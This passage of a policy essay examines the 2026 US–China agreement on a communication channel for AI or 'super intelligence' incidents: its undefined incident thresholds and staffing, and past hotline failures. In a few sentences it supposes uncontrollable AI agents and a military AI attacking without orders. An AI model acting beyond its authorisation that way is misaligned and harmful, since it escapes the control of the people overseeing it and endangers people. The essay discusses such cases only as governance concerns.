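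A notice can still fail to reach the people who need it. Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket it launched on 25 January 1995, but the message did not reach the radar crews. They thought the rocket might be an American missile, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin.

### The American and Chinese texts of September 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. The previous official dialogue took place in May 2024, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. The first session of the new dialogue was part of trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Xi's state visit to Washington followed.

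Both governments published accounts of the visit's results. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announces "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese list, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), contains the same promise but uses "AI" throughout. The White House says the leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese list does not mention this. The difference could matter in an emergency if one government read "SI" as covering only the most advanced models, though Washington has not used it that way so far.

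Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. US Treasury Secretary Bessent came closest to listing incidents when he said that future talks could cover protocols for uncontrollable AI agents and for cyber and biological weapons capabilities reaching non-state actors, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A military AI that attacked without orders might count as an uncontrollable agent, but Bessent did not say so.

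It is also unclear who would answer. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue because they lead the trade talks, and neither commands any forces. If A and B had a similar channel, a warning about the drones might have to pass through a finance ministry before it reached an air defence commander.

The two countries also plan a memorandum between their militaries on crisis communication and prevention, which the Chinese list says they will conclude "as soon as possible". A reprint of the American fact sheet in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) does not mention it. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), an Associated Press report, treats the memorandum and the AI channel as separate steps and calls the Chinese statement light on details. A runaway military AI could fall under both arrangements or neither, depending on terms that nobody has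 published.

### What followed in November

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that their dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, a week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

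The governments were due to work out the details around the Shenzhen summit. On 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met there, Veja's Brazilian report *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* said this was still expected in the following days. The leaders met for an hour, and the clearest result for military AI was the understanding on human involvement, which neither side had explained by 28 November, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). No published terms for the incident channel are known either. Trump and Xi are likely to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

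### Calls that nobody answered

Sceptics can point to crises in which communication between Washington and Beijing failed. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, Jiang Zemin, China's president, did not take a call from President Clinton for about a week. When an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador could not reach Chinese officials for hours. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

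In all three cases China had a grievance against the United States, and refusing to talk was a way to show it. B would want to hear a warning that drones are on their way, but it cannot know what the call is about until it answers. A written message avoids this problem because it arrives even if B won't answer a call.

Another objection is that the state at fault may never send the warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). Armies have more to hide than laboratories. A channel alone does not remove this fear, but an agreed duty to report, like the one in the 1971 agreement, would make a warning look less like an admission of fault.

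The channel may also depend on good trade relations. The truce in the trade war runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If it lapses, the officials who lead the AI dialogue will also be fighting over tariffs. China has cut off military talks over political disputes before, including in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan.

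These objections are strong against a hotline that leaders use only in emergencies, but weaker against one that officers use every day. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. Operators of the Moscow–Washington hotline keep up such a habit by sending each other test messages every hour. Both sides therefore find out within about an hour if the line fails, and someone trained to read an urgent message is already at the desk when one arrives.
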